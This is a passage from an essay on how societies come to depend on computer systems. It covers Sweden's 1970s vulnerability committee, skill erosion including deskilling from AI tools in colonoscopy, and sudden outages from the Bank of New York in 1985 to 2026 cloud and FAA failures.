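Most of the organisations the committee interviewed had no manual fallback, and those that had one could use it for only a limited part of their work. Many said a manual fallback was almost impossible because they would not have enough staff and could not keep paper records up to date. A large firm with many sites, for example, would have had to record every change in its stock twice.

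Only a few users had written a disaster plan. A separate Swedish study in 1977 found no written plan at any of eight technically advanced users. The United States was somewhat better prepared: inspectors visited 28 users of government computers and found written plans at 13, according to a 1976 Senate report that the committee cites.

Some Swedish organisations had instead prepared to replace their computers. Eight of them shared a reserve site with power and data lines already in place, and a supplier had promised to deliver machines quickly. This was a sensible precaution against a fire at one organisation, but it would have been less useful if several had needed the site at once, and useless if their own operators had gone on strike.

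The Swedish state's own war plans assumed that civilian agencies would use computers much less than in peacetime. In effect, the state was counting on partly going back to working without them, although its largest agencies mostly lacked the means to do so. The plans may still have been sound for agencies that could drop much of their usual work, since people accept a lower level of service in a war. But there would also have been too few people to run the computers still in use. By one estimate, men with officer or specialist posts in the wartime forces made up 80 per cent of Swedish computer staff. The committee noted that this would be less of a problem if more women worked with computers.

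### How firmly did the committee rule out a return?

The committee wrote that there was hardly any way back to manual systems, whether the computers controlled an industrial process or ran a large administration. Without careful planning, it said, people who tried to go back would probably have to start again after a period of chaos. It attributed the difficulty of going back to the money already invested in computers, the connections between systems, and pride, because organisations did not like to admit that they should never have introduced a particular system.

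The committee sometimes described a return as impossible and at other times as slow. It thought that probably nobody could ever close the larger systems that depended on others. But it also said that closing many of the central systems would take at least as long as developing them had. Some had taken a very long time to develop. The national computer register of property, for example, covered only a small part of the country's properties more than ten years after the decision to create it.

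The interviews are good evidence that Swedish institutions could not have coped with a long, sudden outage in 1978. They are weaker evidence about a planned withdrawal, because the committee asked what fallbacks people had, not what they could build with ten years and a budget. It had little reason to ask that, since it assumed from the start that a technically developed society cannot do without data processing.

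### Spreading the risk

Sårbarhetskommittén nevertheless thought Sweden could reduce its vulnerability a good deal. It drafted a law under which public bodies, apart from the armed forces, would need a licence for any computer use that might pose a risk. The licensing authority would examine the system's staff, location, documentation and connections to other systems, and would ask what would happen if the system stopped. It could then require both computerised and manual fallbacks, along with tested disaster plans. It would refuse a licence only in exceptional cases. Systems already in use would have five years before the law applied to them, unless their owners made major changes sooner.

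One reason the committee gave for insisting on fallbacks was that an organisation that knows it can keep operating after a disaster, even if poorly, needs to spend less on preventing one. It also reported that IBM had found its fairly simple disaster plan very useful after a fire, mainly because everyone had been made to think in advance about what they would do.

The committee recommended developing systems centrally but running them in many places, to counter concentration. Computers were becoming smaller and cheaper, which made this easier than it had been in the 1960s. If a central office and a local office held the same records, each could help the other reconstruct them. Sweden's county administrations already had largely identical systems, so in an emergency one county could process another's data, much as Bank of America's centres might have covered for one another.

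The committee acknowledged that decentralisation could make an organisation more dependent on data links and on its staff, since each site needs people who understand the system. Identical systems can also share a fault, which would leave no neighbouring county able to help.

The committee was more lenient with private firms, which would need a licence only for registers of the population or of people who might interest a foreign intelligence service. Important banks, insurers, manufacturers, transport companies and retailers would have to notify the authority about their computers and would receive advice. The committee expected most firms to solve their problems voluntarily, partly because commercial pressure sometimes made them take security more seriously than public bodies did. A later inquiry published by the Swedish government (Regeringen) gives a reason to doubt that expectation,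 because it found that customers demanded new features far more than security and that suppliers therefore treated security as secondary. A firm that pays for a fallback its customers never notice may lose business to competitors without one.

### What Sweden did about it

Two of the seven members, Olof Hertz and P-G Vinge, dissented from the final report, and a third, Jan Freese, added a separate statement. In Svensk Tidskrift in 1978, Freese had compared starting up a large computer system to steering a supertanker, because people have to set the course long in advance while the world keeps changing.

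Parliament had adopted some similar ideas before the committee finished. It accepted the principle that each government activity should run its own large computer operations and spread them out where suitable, partly to reduce vulnerability. It also created a delegation to follow computer policy, including security and vulnerability.

The clearest result after 1979 was a method for finding weaknesses. By 1986, when the consultants Butler Cox reported on the subject, Sweden had a Vulnerability Board, which sponsored a form of risk analysis called Security by Analysis. Butler Cox found surprisingly little experience of risk analysis among its clients except in Sweden, where organisations had used the board's method extensively. This fits the committee's wish for active advice, though a risk analysis only identifies a missing fallback, which somebody must then pay for.

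Not everyone thought this was enough. In their January 1990 parliamentary motion *Säkerhets- och sårbarhetsfrågorna*, Friggebo, Annerstedt and colleagues (1990) asked the government for a new inquiry into security and vulnerability in the computer society. In 2007, two experts at Swedish defence agencies warned that a large attack on Sweden's computers could paralyse the country within hours, according to The Local's *Cyber attack 'could paralyse Sweden'* (2007). Their warning was a forecast, so it doesn't show whether the earlier measures had failed. Sweden might have been even worse off without them, and by then it also depended on the internet and mobile phones.

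### Other governments

Sårbarhetskommittén knew of no other country that had published a general inquiry of this kind, though several were working on parts of the problem. Finland had set up a committee to decide which computer systems were vital to society and make sure they had disaster plans. In 1978 Norway drafted rules on computer security in government, covering backup routines, documentation and reliance on trustworthy staff. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, had put vulnerability on the agenda of a working party and planned a high-level conference for March 1980.

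Norway had also found that listing important computers could create a security risk. Its data protection law required a public list of the personal registers that needed a licence. One of the bodies consulted on the bill warned that the list would be invaluable to anyone who wanted to create chaos or take over essential parts of the state, so the law let the government leave registers out for security reasons. Green's proposal at Villa Serbelloni to identify society's "critical links" would have carried the same risk.

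Canada was more worried about computers in the United States, where Canadian organisations sent a lot of their data for processing. Some politicians and officials asked whether this threatened the country's sovereignty. In February 1981, the communications minister set up a task force to study what the rapid growth of data flows across borders meant for the economy (Government of Canada, 1982). A Canadian firm with an excellent plan for its own machines might still lose its records because of an American strike, court order or law.

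### The American reply

The American computer scientist Willis Ware (1981), in *Security, Privacy, and National Vulnerability*, called the argument that "a computer is different" a myth in many cases. He suggested that there were technical or other answers to several dangers the Swedish committee had raised, including damage to individual computer centres, foreign manipulation of national systems and data lines that passed through many countries.

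Ware and four others then wrote a report for AFIPS, a federation of American computing societies, on the resilience of American society. AFIPS published it in 1982, and the trade newspaper *Computerworld* summed it up in the headline "AFIPS Finds U.S. Not Vulnerable in DP [data processing] Disasters". *Resiliency of the computerized society*, a paper at the federation's 1983 conference, was more cautious. It accepted that computers supported nearly every part of a modern society and that a failure could spread through a network and seriously impair a whole area of national life. But it concluded that modern societies, or at least the United States, "still appear to be resilient", and suggested ways to keep them so.

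This may be consistent with what the Swedish committee found. Even if many of its institutions would stop within a week of losing their computers, a country can still get through that week because customers wait, competitors take over some of the work and people improvise, as the Irish did when their banks closed. The committee looked mainly at individual users and what they lacked, while the American paper examined whether society as a whole could absorb the disruption without lasting damage.

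The two countries also faced different risks. American companies made most of the world's computers, so the United States had much less to fear from a foreign embargo on spare parts. The United States was also far larger, and Sweden was planning for a possible invasion. Neither group was quite neutral, since a committee under a defence ministry can be expected to look for threats, and a federation of computing societies has some interest in reassuring the public about computers. The word "still" in the American conclusion also leaves open how long the resilience would last.

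Sweden had started from what an enemy might do to its computers. The U.S. Office of Technology Assessment took another approach in *Computer-Based National Information Systems* (1981), which aimed in part to explain to nonexperts the role of these systems in American society and to give them a framework for understanding the policy issues.

### A hazard or a loss of choice?

Kelly Gotlieb and Allan Borodin, computer scientists at the University of Toronto, had already argued in *Social Issues in Computing* (1973) that people should decide what they wanted from computers before worrying about how to make them safe. DiMarco (2023), in *Fifty years of Social Issues in Computing, and the Impact of AI*, believes it was the first textbook on computing and society. Gotlieb and Borodin doubted that machines would soon match human judgement in many tasks, but expected people and computers to achieve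 a great deal together. For that reason, they wrote, people had to ask "whether the purposes are socially desirable".

Weizenbaum also asked about purposes, and he thought institutions had made themselves dependent by failing to consider alternatives. The Swedish committee agreed with him about the history, saying that the state had not steered the spread of computers, that nobody had assessed the combined risks even within government, and that some unnecessary systems stayed in use because of prestige. But it treated the resulting dependence as a hazard that good design could reduce, like fire or flooding.

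Officials could act on this advice. A licensing authority can require an agency to keep a second copy of its records in another town, but would find it much harder to decide whether the country needs the agency's computer at all. But the authority would rarely have challenged a well-designed system that nobody needed. And since the committee thought manual work was mostly infeasible, an agency that followed its advice would probably have survived the loss of its computer by switching to another one.

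## Why does dependence on a computer system become harder to reverse?

Sweden's defence minister told the vulnerability committee that the chances of returning to manual work kept shrinking. When an institution first switches on a new computer, it usually still has the staff, paper and habits to work without it, as Bank of America did while its bookkeepers were checking ERMA. It loses these gradually and for different reasons, and some are much easier to get back than others.

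### More work than people can do

A computer makes each piece of work cheaper, so institutions take on more of it. *Incomprehensible Computer Systems* (Rosenberg, 1980), a master's thesis that Weizenbaum supervised at MIT, cites a remark by John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, that someone on a good salary could not afford to spend a week doing by hand what a computer could do in five minutes. If the week is 40 hours, the computer is 480 times as fast. An office that used a tenth of this advantage to take on more work would do 48 times as much as before, and would need 48 times its old staff to do it all by hand. The people in Butler's treatise were in the same position with steam.

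A simple model of a bank's payments shows what this does to an outage. Let *a* be the number of payments that arrive each day, *m* the bank's manual capacity, *c* the number its computer can process in a day, and *T* the length of the outage in days. On each day of the outage, *a* − *m* payments go unprocessed, so the backlog at the end is:

(*a* − *m*)*T*

When the computer comes back, it still has to process the *a* payments that arrive each day, which leaves only *c* − *a* of its capacity for the old ones. The number of days it needs to clear the backlog is therefore:

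(*a* − *m*)*T* / (*c* − *a*)

Suppose that a million payments arrive each day, that staff can handle 100,000 of them, that the computer can process 1,250,000, and that it is off for three days. The backlog is 900,000 × 3, or 2.7 million payments. The computer has 250,000 payments a day to spare, so recovery takes 10.8 days. Changing one number at a time gives very different results:

| Arrivals per day | Manual capacity | Computer capacity | Backlog after 3 days | Days to clear |
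|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 1,250,000 | 1.5 million | 6 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 1,250,000 | 2.7 million | 10.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 1,250,000 | 3 million | 12 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 1,100,000 | 2.7 million | 27 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 1,050,000 | 2.7 million | 54 |
| 1,100,000 | 100,000 | 1,250,000 | 3 million | 20 |

Once clerks can do only a tenth of the work by hand, losing them adds little more than a day to the recovery. Losing spare computer capacity lengthens it far more. A manager who looked only at recovery times would sensibly dismiss the last clerks and buy a bigger computer, and the bank would then have nothing to fall back on if the computer stayed off. In the example, 10 per cent more payments nearly double the recovery time, because they add to the backlog and also use up spare computer capacity.

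In a permanent reversion, the backlog keeps growing unless *m* is at least as large as *a*. The bank can raise *m* by hiring people, or it can lower *a* by dropping tasks, as Weizenbaum had in mind when he suggested that some were not worth doing.

The model leaves out deadlines. If the bank in the main example processes payments strictly in order of arrival, about 8.7 million will take more than a day, because the queue also delays payments that arrive after the computer is back. If it handles new payments first, no more than 2.7 million will be that late, but some of those will wait more than ten days. The model also leaves out how the bank and its customers' businesses affect each other. It assumes constant rates, but in a real outage customers may send the same payment twice or give up, and clerks may tire or improve with practice.

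An institution can limit the damage by deciding in advance which work comes first. If a tenth of the payments are wages and pensions, and staff can identify them without the computer, a manual capacity of 100,000 payments is enough to keep paying wages and pensions indefinitely.

### Skills that nobody practises

Manual capacity can also fall while the workload stays the same, because people leave or forget how to do the work. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why people may be least able to take over when they are most needed. The paper is mainly about operators of automated industrial plants, who watch the controls and step in when something goes wrong.

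Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching a screen may end up controlling the process like an inexperienced one. When experienced operators move a process to a new level by hand, they make few adjustments and the output changes smoothly. With inexperienced operators, it swings around the target. Operators will probably have to take over when the process is behaving strangely, which requires more skill than usual. They also need to know what the plant has been doing. Manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for this, but there is no time to do that in an emergency.

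Knowledge also fades. Bainbridge thought classroom teaching was a poor substitute for experience, because people learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Many of the people supervising automated plants in the early 1980s had once run them by hand. Bainbridge reported a concern that the new systems were "riding on their skills", which later generations of operators could not be expected to have. Manual control can therefore seem a reliable fallback for twenty years and then be lost when the experienced operators retire.

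She suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator if managers found that idea laughable. But nobody can program a simulator with a fault that nobody has thought of. Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators so rarely have to step in.

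Bainbridge's paper is short and relies mainly on other people's studies of industrial plants and cockpits. Her point about knowledge applies to most offices, but the one about physical skills fits a bank less well, because a clerk doesn't need a pilot's timing.

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes an accounting firm in northern Europe with nearly 1,000 employees. The firm used a program to calculate how much value its clients' long-lasting assets lost each year, which is complicated because the figures for tax can differ from those in the accounts. To simplify its computer systems, the firm replaced the program with one that left more of this work to people. The accountants found they had forgotten how to do it and had to relearn it on the job. One of them said that checking the tax figures in a spreadsheet was "painstaking" but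 made the whole process clearer.

The firm had used the program for seven years according to this account, but for over a decade according to the same team's earlier paper, *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018). The earlier paper points out that a loss of skill can stay hidden for as long as the system is running. Staff may therefore honestly overstate how much they can do manually, which is a serious problem for anyone estimating that capacity. But the evidence comes from interviews at one firm, and nobody had tested the accountants before the program arrived. They also relearned the work, though with the help of spreadsheets.

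### Endoscopists in Poland and Norway

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) measured this problem at four Polish centres where doctors use a flexible camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI software that marks suspected growths on the screen, and from then on they used it on some days but not others. The study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*), compares examinations in the three months before the software arrived with unassisted examinations in the three months afterwards.

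The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before they began using the software, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations. After they began using it, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of the 648 examinations they did on days without it. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. The researchers suggest that people who get used to such software become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they have to decide without it.

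Critics have offered other explanations. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, noted that the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. He also doubted that people with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. Budzyń and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to the suspension of Poland's bowel cancer screening programme, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Those patients may have differed from the earlier ones. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study has no figures for how long the doctors spent looking, which can affect how much they find.

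The fall is harder to interpret because the detection rate was also lower on days with the software. The doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of those examinations, compared with 28.4 per cent originally, though this difference was not statistically significant. The doctors could have lost skill that the software only partly made up for, but busier doctors or patients with fewer adenomas could also explain both results.

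Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues argued in a 2025 letter to the journal, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, that doctors may have shifted their attention to other parts of the examination. They recommended regular practice with the software off. But the Polish doctors were already working without it in nearly half of their examinations in the second period. If the software did cause the fall, that practice did not prevent it. In a reply printed with the letter, the Polish researchers described their study as "hypothesis-generating" and called for better trials.

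A Norwegian trial with more examinations but fewer doctors found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, while and after they used AI software. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before they had the software, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rates were 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 per cent. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's detection rate differed significantly between the first and last periods.

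Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days. If so, people might do worse while they alternate between working with and without a machine, then recover once it is gone, which would be encouraging for planned withdrawals. But the Norwegian trial ignored polyps under 5 millimetres, so it could have missed part of a similar decline. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas found per examination barely changed, so the doctors there may have been missing mostly small growths. In addition, three of the less experienced Norwegian doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations after giving up the software.

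We learn little from either study about people who have never worked without the machine. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a trial in which researchers at Anthropic gave 52 software engineers a basic coding task and prompted half of them to use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the engineers with the assistant scored 50 per cent on average and the others 67 per cent. The trial covered only one task, but the result fits Bainbridge's concern that later generations cannot relearn skills they never had.

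### The Navy goes back to the stars

The US Navy let celestial navigation lapse across much of the service and then began to restore it. Sailors using this method work out a ship's position by measuring the angles of the stars with a sextant. Military Times' *Naval Academy reinstates celestial navigation* (2015) recounts that midshipmen in Annapolis studied it for more than a century. By 1995, Global Positioning System (GPS) satellites could fix a position to within feet, and in 1998 the academy cut its course. The Navy ended training in the fleet in 2006. Ryan Rogers, who helped run the academy's navigation department, said the problem was that "there's no backup."

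The Navy resumed celestial navigation training for ships' navigators in 2011, and the Naval Academy brought back three hours of teaching in 2015. *Military Times* attributes this to the growing threat of cyber attacks. The Navy's own account, *Charting a New Course* (Arneson, 2015), says cyber attacks are not the most likely cause of a failure and also mentions electrical faults and broken satellites.

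The Navy had several advantages over a bank in returning to a manual method. The Naval Academy still owned its sextants, and the US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching celestial navigation and shared its materials. Volume was not a problem, because each ship needs only one officer with a sextant to find its position, however many other ships there are. A skilled navigator can get within about 1.5 miles, which is accurate enough in mid-ocean but not in a narrow channel.

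*Military Times* points out that three hours of theory will not make anyone skilled. Rogers himself studied the stars for two weeks in 2004 before joining a cruiser, where he never needed a sextant. The academy's offshore sailing team comes closer to Bainbridge's remedy, because in a race to Bermuda it stops using GPS once the boats are 50 miles from shore.

The Navigation Foundation, a private group, tried to keep in touch with people who could teach celestial navigation in a national emergency. It had more than 500 navigators at its peak but disbanded in 2002. "The old celestial navigators all passed away," said its founder, Terry Carraway, who was 88. A list of experts preserves a skill only while the experts live, unless they train successors.

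### Records that people cannot read

Staff trained to work without the computer still need records. Keeping a second set on paper costs money every day, and an institution that trusts its computer has little reason to pay for it. A bank with a million accounts that printed 50 balances to a page would need 20,000 pages for a complete list. Printing the list weekly instead of daily would cut the cost by six-sevenths, but some balances could be nearly a week out of date when the clerks needed them.

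Somebody who takes over by hand may also need the history behind the figures as well as the latest balances. In the work the Finnish accountants had to relearn, differences between a company's accounts and its tax reports can build up over several years, which makes a mismatch hard to trace to its source.

Still, this loss is among the easier ones to reverse if there is time. While the computer is working, its owners can print what they need or copy it into a form that other machines can read. Machine-only records are therefore much more dangerous in a sudden outage than in a planned withdrawal. The danger is greatest when someone takes or destroys the data itself, as when thieves stole Imperial Chemical Industries' tapes and backups.

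### Systems built on top

A computer system also becomes harder to remove when other systems start to use it. Suppose a pensions office puts its list of names and addresses on a computer. At first, it could return to card files at its own expense. Then the tax authority starts copying the list every night, and local hospitals use that copy to send out appointments. If the pensions office now goes back to cards, the hospitals will send letters to old addresses, and the office may not know that the hospitals depend on its list.

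People also adapt to a system's faults. According to Rosenberg, users who cannot find the source of an error, or cannot afford to fix it, can either abandon the system or change their behaviour to suit its quirks. She thought that all too often they depended on the system too much to consider going back to older methods. Once they have adapted, even a replacement without the fault may cause trouble. For example, if the pensions office's computer always cuts surnames to twelve letters, the hospitals may have arranged their own files to match.

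The owner can slow this by keeping a list of everyone who uses the system and supplying them with data in a simple format that another computer, or a clerk, could also produce. Switching the system off for an hour at a quiet time would reveal users missing from the list. Such connections rarely make removal impossible, but the hospitals and the tax authority need another source of addresses before the pensions office can stop supplying them, so a decision the office could once make alone now needs three institutions to agree.

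### When nobody understands the whole

Michie warned in 1973 about cities that depended on networks nobody fully understood. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner made a similar point about technological society in general, describing a web of connections that was "no longer comprehensible to anyone". People have to take on faith that the parts work, that other specialists know what they are doing, and that the whole fits together reasonably well.

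Rosenberg opens her thesis with this passage and applies the worry to computers. She argues that whether a system is incomprehensible depends on who is trying to understand it and why. An airline's reservation system may be clear to the clerks who use it every day but baffling to the analysts who have to modify it. Like Weizenbaum, she thinks large systems are especially likely to become incomprehensible, because so many people work on them that they end up with no real authors.

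Dependence on a computer system becomes harder to reverse when people no longer fully understand what the system does, because they need that knowledge to replace it or to have clerks produce the same results by hand. If a benefits agency has changed its program every year for twenty years, some of its rules may exist only in the code. The agency can write new rules, but then some people's payments will change, and it may be unable to explain why the old payments were different. Users who cannot check a system's results also have a poor idea of when to stop using it, which is the problem Wiener raised.

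A computer system can be very large and still be comprehensible. Rosenberg's example is MACSYMA, a very large program that solved calculus problems. Few of its users knew how the code worked, but they could check its answers against a well-established mathematical theory. She concluded that people cope with complex systems mainly by understanding the problem rather than the program. An institution that keeps experts in its own subject can therefore recognise bad results and design another way of working. But this expertise doesn't give it the capacity to do the work manually, since a mathematician who fully understands an answer from MACSYMA may still need a week to work it out by hand.

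Rosenberg was sceptical of technical remedies. She thought that well-structured programs and proofs that a program meets its specification help people understand the code, but not the larger system, which includes the people who chose the problem and those who use the results. She supports her case mostly with argument and the work of other writers. She cites only hearsay for her claim that a vice-president of the computer maker Burroughs thought incomprehensibility was the industry's most serious problem.

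### The cost of changing

Even when an institution understands its system and has an alternative, keeping the system may be cheaper than switching. Suppose the system costs $1 million a year to run and a better one would cost $800,000, but converting records, rewriting programs and retraining staff would cost $2 million. Switching would take ten years to pay for itself. An institution choosing for the first time would buy the better system, while one that already has the old system may reasonably keep it. Each program added to the old system makes switching more expensive.

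Returning to manual work is usually harder to justify financially. If manual work costs more each year than the computer, the change never pays for itself, and the institution has to justify it as insurance or on grounds other than cost. Money already spent on the computer is not a good reason to keep it, although the Swedish committee thought past investment and pride both influenced such decisions. Rosenberg thought there was social pressure too, because people who suggested checking a computer's results risked looking behind the times and missing promotion.

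Institutions sometimes give up a system despite these difficulties. Managers at the accounting firm wanted simpler, more uniform systems, so the firm gave up a program that its accountants liked and accepted extra manual work. Institutions can also try a system before they reorganise around it. Zhou, a gastroenterologist at Stanford, reports that her endoscopy unit tested AI software for three months. The doctors found adenomas in 40.1 per cent of examinations with the software and 41.8 per cent without it, which was not a statistically significant difference. The unit did not continue using the software.

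## What happens when computer systems stop without warning?

Sudden outages are the closest thing we have to an experiment on Darrach's claim about breakdown. But engineers rush to restore the computer, and most outages end within a day or two. An institution that collapses in that time must have depended heavily on the computer, but if it survives, we still don't know how it would have managed for a month.

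### When banks cannot pay

In 1985 the Bank of New York was a middleman in the market for US government bonds. It took bonds from sellers, paid for them and passed them on to buyers, who then paid the bank. On 21 November its software failed and it could no longer pass the bonds on, according to *Discount Window Lending* (Ennis and Price, 2015). But it still received bonds and paid for them, so its debt kept growing.

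At one point the bank was $30 billion short, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Volcker Tells of $30-Billion Bank 'Glitch'*. It borrowed $22.6 billion from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, a record for a loan of this kind, and had presumably covered the rest of the shortfall by then. Paul Volcker, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, blamed "something in the nature of a glitch". At an illustrative annual rate of 8 per cent, one night's interest on the loan would have been about $5 million.

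The bank could at least offer good security, because the same fault had left it holding about $23 billion of government bonds that belonged with its customers. RealClearMarkets' opinion piece *There's Much More Going On Than You've Been Led to Believe* (2021) makes this point and asks what would have happened if the bank had been stuck with junk bonds instead.

The next morning, the New York Fed widened the partial outage by halting all the bank's securities transactions on Fedwire, its network for moving money and government bonds, for about an hour and a half. This gave the bank time to sort out the problem and start collecting what its customers owed. If the bank's computer had failed completely, the debt would have stopped growing without the Fed's help, but the sellers would have been left with bonds they expected to have sold.

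The main fallback was credit. A central bank can lend almost any amount overnight, but it could not have supplied thousands of trained clerks as quickly. However, a loan only gives somebody time to repair the computer. If the repair had taken a month, the Fed would have had to keep lending while the buyers waited for their bonds. Ennis and Price add that a bank that expects to be able to borrow in an emergency may spend too little on preventing one. In May 1986 the Fed announced a policy on very large loans caused by computer breakdowns (Federal Reserve, *Policy to deal with exceptionally large borrowings from discount window*, 1986).

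The same bank had a longer outage in September 2001, when the attack on the World Trade Center put both of its main computer centres for bond transactions out of action. It relied partly on a third centre in New Jersey, but many of the communication lines were down for much of the week. The chief operating officer of a firm that processed bond trades told Time that he had to send the records of $400 billion in deals to the bank by taxi. Computers had presumably produced those records, so the taxi replaced only the telephone line, which was a much smaller step backwards than returning to ledgers.

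In a more recent failure, on 16 November 2026, a software bug stopped JPMorgan Chase customers from logging in or moving money for much of the day. Kerravala (2026), in *Six days, six outages*, notes that it also affected transfers through the payment service Zelle and customers of other banks who were dealing with Chase. Those banks' computers were working, but the transactions also needed Chase's. Kerravala gives no figure for the losses. Many of the payments were probably late rather than lost, but a delay matters a great deal to someone without savings whose rent is due.

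### A day without email

Many institutions now run their software in the cloud, renting it, or the computers it runs on, from a supplier with large data centres. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) lists Microsoft's failure of 12 November 2026 first. It began at 16:20 UTC and lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, according to *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (365Fanatic, 2026). Most users of Microsoft's email service could not reach their mailboxes, though the severity varied by region and over time.

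Microsoft needed another twelve hours to clear the delayed email and finish its checks. By the backlog formula, a system that had been completely off for the whole outage would need capacity for about three times its normal workload to catch up in twelve hours. Microsoft's system was only partly off, and people probably sent less email once they knew it wasn't working, so it may have had much less spare capacity than that.

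Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the outage to a hidden defect in the servers that direct traffic to the email service. The defect appeared only when three ordinary things happened together: some servers were out of use for planned maintenance, Microsoft had moved traffic from its Teams software onto the email servers, and North American traffic was at its peak. The overloaded servers stopped responding, and the system automatically sent their traffic elsewhere. According to Kerravala, safeguards that should have kept the problem within one region also failed.

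In earlier decades, Bank of America's regional centres and Sweden's counties could in principle have covered for one another in this way. This works only if they have enough spare capacity. Otherwise, an arrangement that protects people from small faults can spread a larger one. Suppose ten identical servers each run at 80 per cent of capacity. If two fail, the other eight will be full. If a third fails, seven servers will have to do the work of eight, and they may start to fail as well.

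During a global outage of Microsoft's email and other services, people in 74 countries and territories reported problems within an hour, according to ABC News' *Microsoft says services fully restored after hourslong global outage* (2026). The governments of Japan, Singapore and Australia said the outage had affected some of their work. A judge in Manchester sent a jury home and said the delays showed the danger of relying on technology. Chan (2026) reported in *Microsoft struggles to restore email and other services in a global outage* that British police could not receive crime reports online and asked people to telephone about anything urgent.

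The police had a good fallback because the public already knew how to use it and the telephones were working. Offices with nothing urgent to do could wait. Jeremy Singer, a computer scientist at the University of Glasgow, told the Associated Press that many office workers felt they were having "a virtual snow day".

Nobody has produced a reliable total for the losses. A Microsoft reseller told Haranas's magazine, CRN, that customers had lost "millions and millions of dollars". Haranas also cites an estimate from the monitoring company New Relic that serious business outages cost an average of $1.85 million an hour. At that rate, a single firm would have lost about $44 million during Microsoft's outage. This might be right for a large online shop that could not take orders, but it seems far too high for an office that could keep working by telephone.

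Two other failures on Haranas's list had physical causes. In March, drones hit several Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, damaging the buildings and cutting off their power. Some of the water used to fight the fires did further damage. Customers had to move their work to Amazon data centres elsewhere. In October, a fault in an underground cable cut the main power supply to one of Google's data centres in London. This disrupted services for about six hours, affecting banks, courts, hospitals and the Royal Mail. Google also found a logic error in the equipment that controlled the power.

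In the 1970s, Sweden's vulnerability committee worried about both attacks and the concentration of computer systems. Cloud companies have reduced the danger that a customer will lose everything in one fire, because they can move its work to another city. But moving the work doesn't help when the fault is in software used in all the cities, as it was at Microsoft.

Even a backup system can cause an outage. The day after Microsoft's failure began, more than 10,000 companies lost access to the Workday software they rely on for personnel and finance. Kerravala attributes the outage to an unintended connection between Workday's live databases and its separate disaster recovery system.

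### Aircraft on the ground and a fire in Daejeon

Also on 13 November 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped aircraft from taking off anywhere in the United States. The network linking its air traffic control centres had become unreliable, disrupting communications at 17 of them, according to EconoTimes' *FAA Network Instability Disrupts 17 Centers, Prompts Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026). It was the second nationwide stop since the attacks of September 2001, according to PBS News' *Thousands of flights canceled as airlines work to recover* (2026). The first was in January 2023, when a computer system that sends notices to pilots malfunctioned.

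The failure happened during work to modernise the network. Berger and Rose (2026), in *FAA blames Friday's ground stop on 'equipment issue' during telecoms network upgrade*, reported that the first inquiries pointed to L3Harris, a contractor that was updating old equipment at a remote site. L3Harris later said that two types of router had been incompatible. Work meant to prevent a sudden outage can therefore cause one, which gives managers another reason to put off replacing old equipment.

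The nationwide ground stop lasted about five hours, according to CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (2026), and airlines were still recovering the next day. Airlines cancelled 12,462 flights on the day of the stop. The FAA said that the failure did not cause all of these cancellations, though some reports attribute them all to it.

Keeping aircraft on the ground is a safe fallback even when there is no capacity to manage traffic manually. Passengers miss important events and airlines lose money, but controllers don't have to direct a full day's traffic with information they can't trust. An air traffic system can stop like this because most journeys can wait, but hospitals and missile warning centres have no equivalent fallback.

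The South Korean government had a more serious outage in September 2025, when a fire broke out at its data centre in Daejeon. The fire and the emergency shutdown that followed stopped hundreds of public services, and many were still off weeks later. The government also lost a shared drive where civil servants saved their work, because there was no other copy.

A government can restart a lost service on other computers and tell people to visit an office in the meantime. But it can replace lost files only if somebody remembers what was in them or kept another version.

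### Missiles that were not there

In 1979 and 1980, American officers had to decide within minutes whether to trust their computers' warnings of missile attack. The North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), which the United States and Canada run together, collected satellite and radar data at a command centre inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, and its computers sent warnings to three other American command posts. The computers kept running but sent warnings of attacks that were not happening, so the officers had to do without them for a few minutes.

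On 9 November 1979, data from a simulated attack got into the live warning system, and NORAD's display showed more than 200 missiles on their way from submarines. But the radars and satellites were working normally and had detected none of them. Officers began to notice such contradictions within about a minute and decided in under six minutes that the warning was false. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, explained the incident to President Carter in a memorandum that appears in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979).

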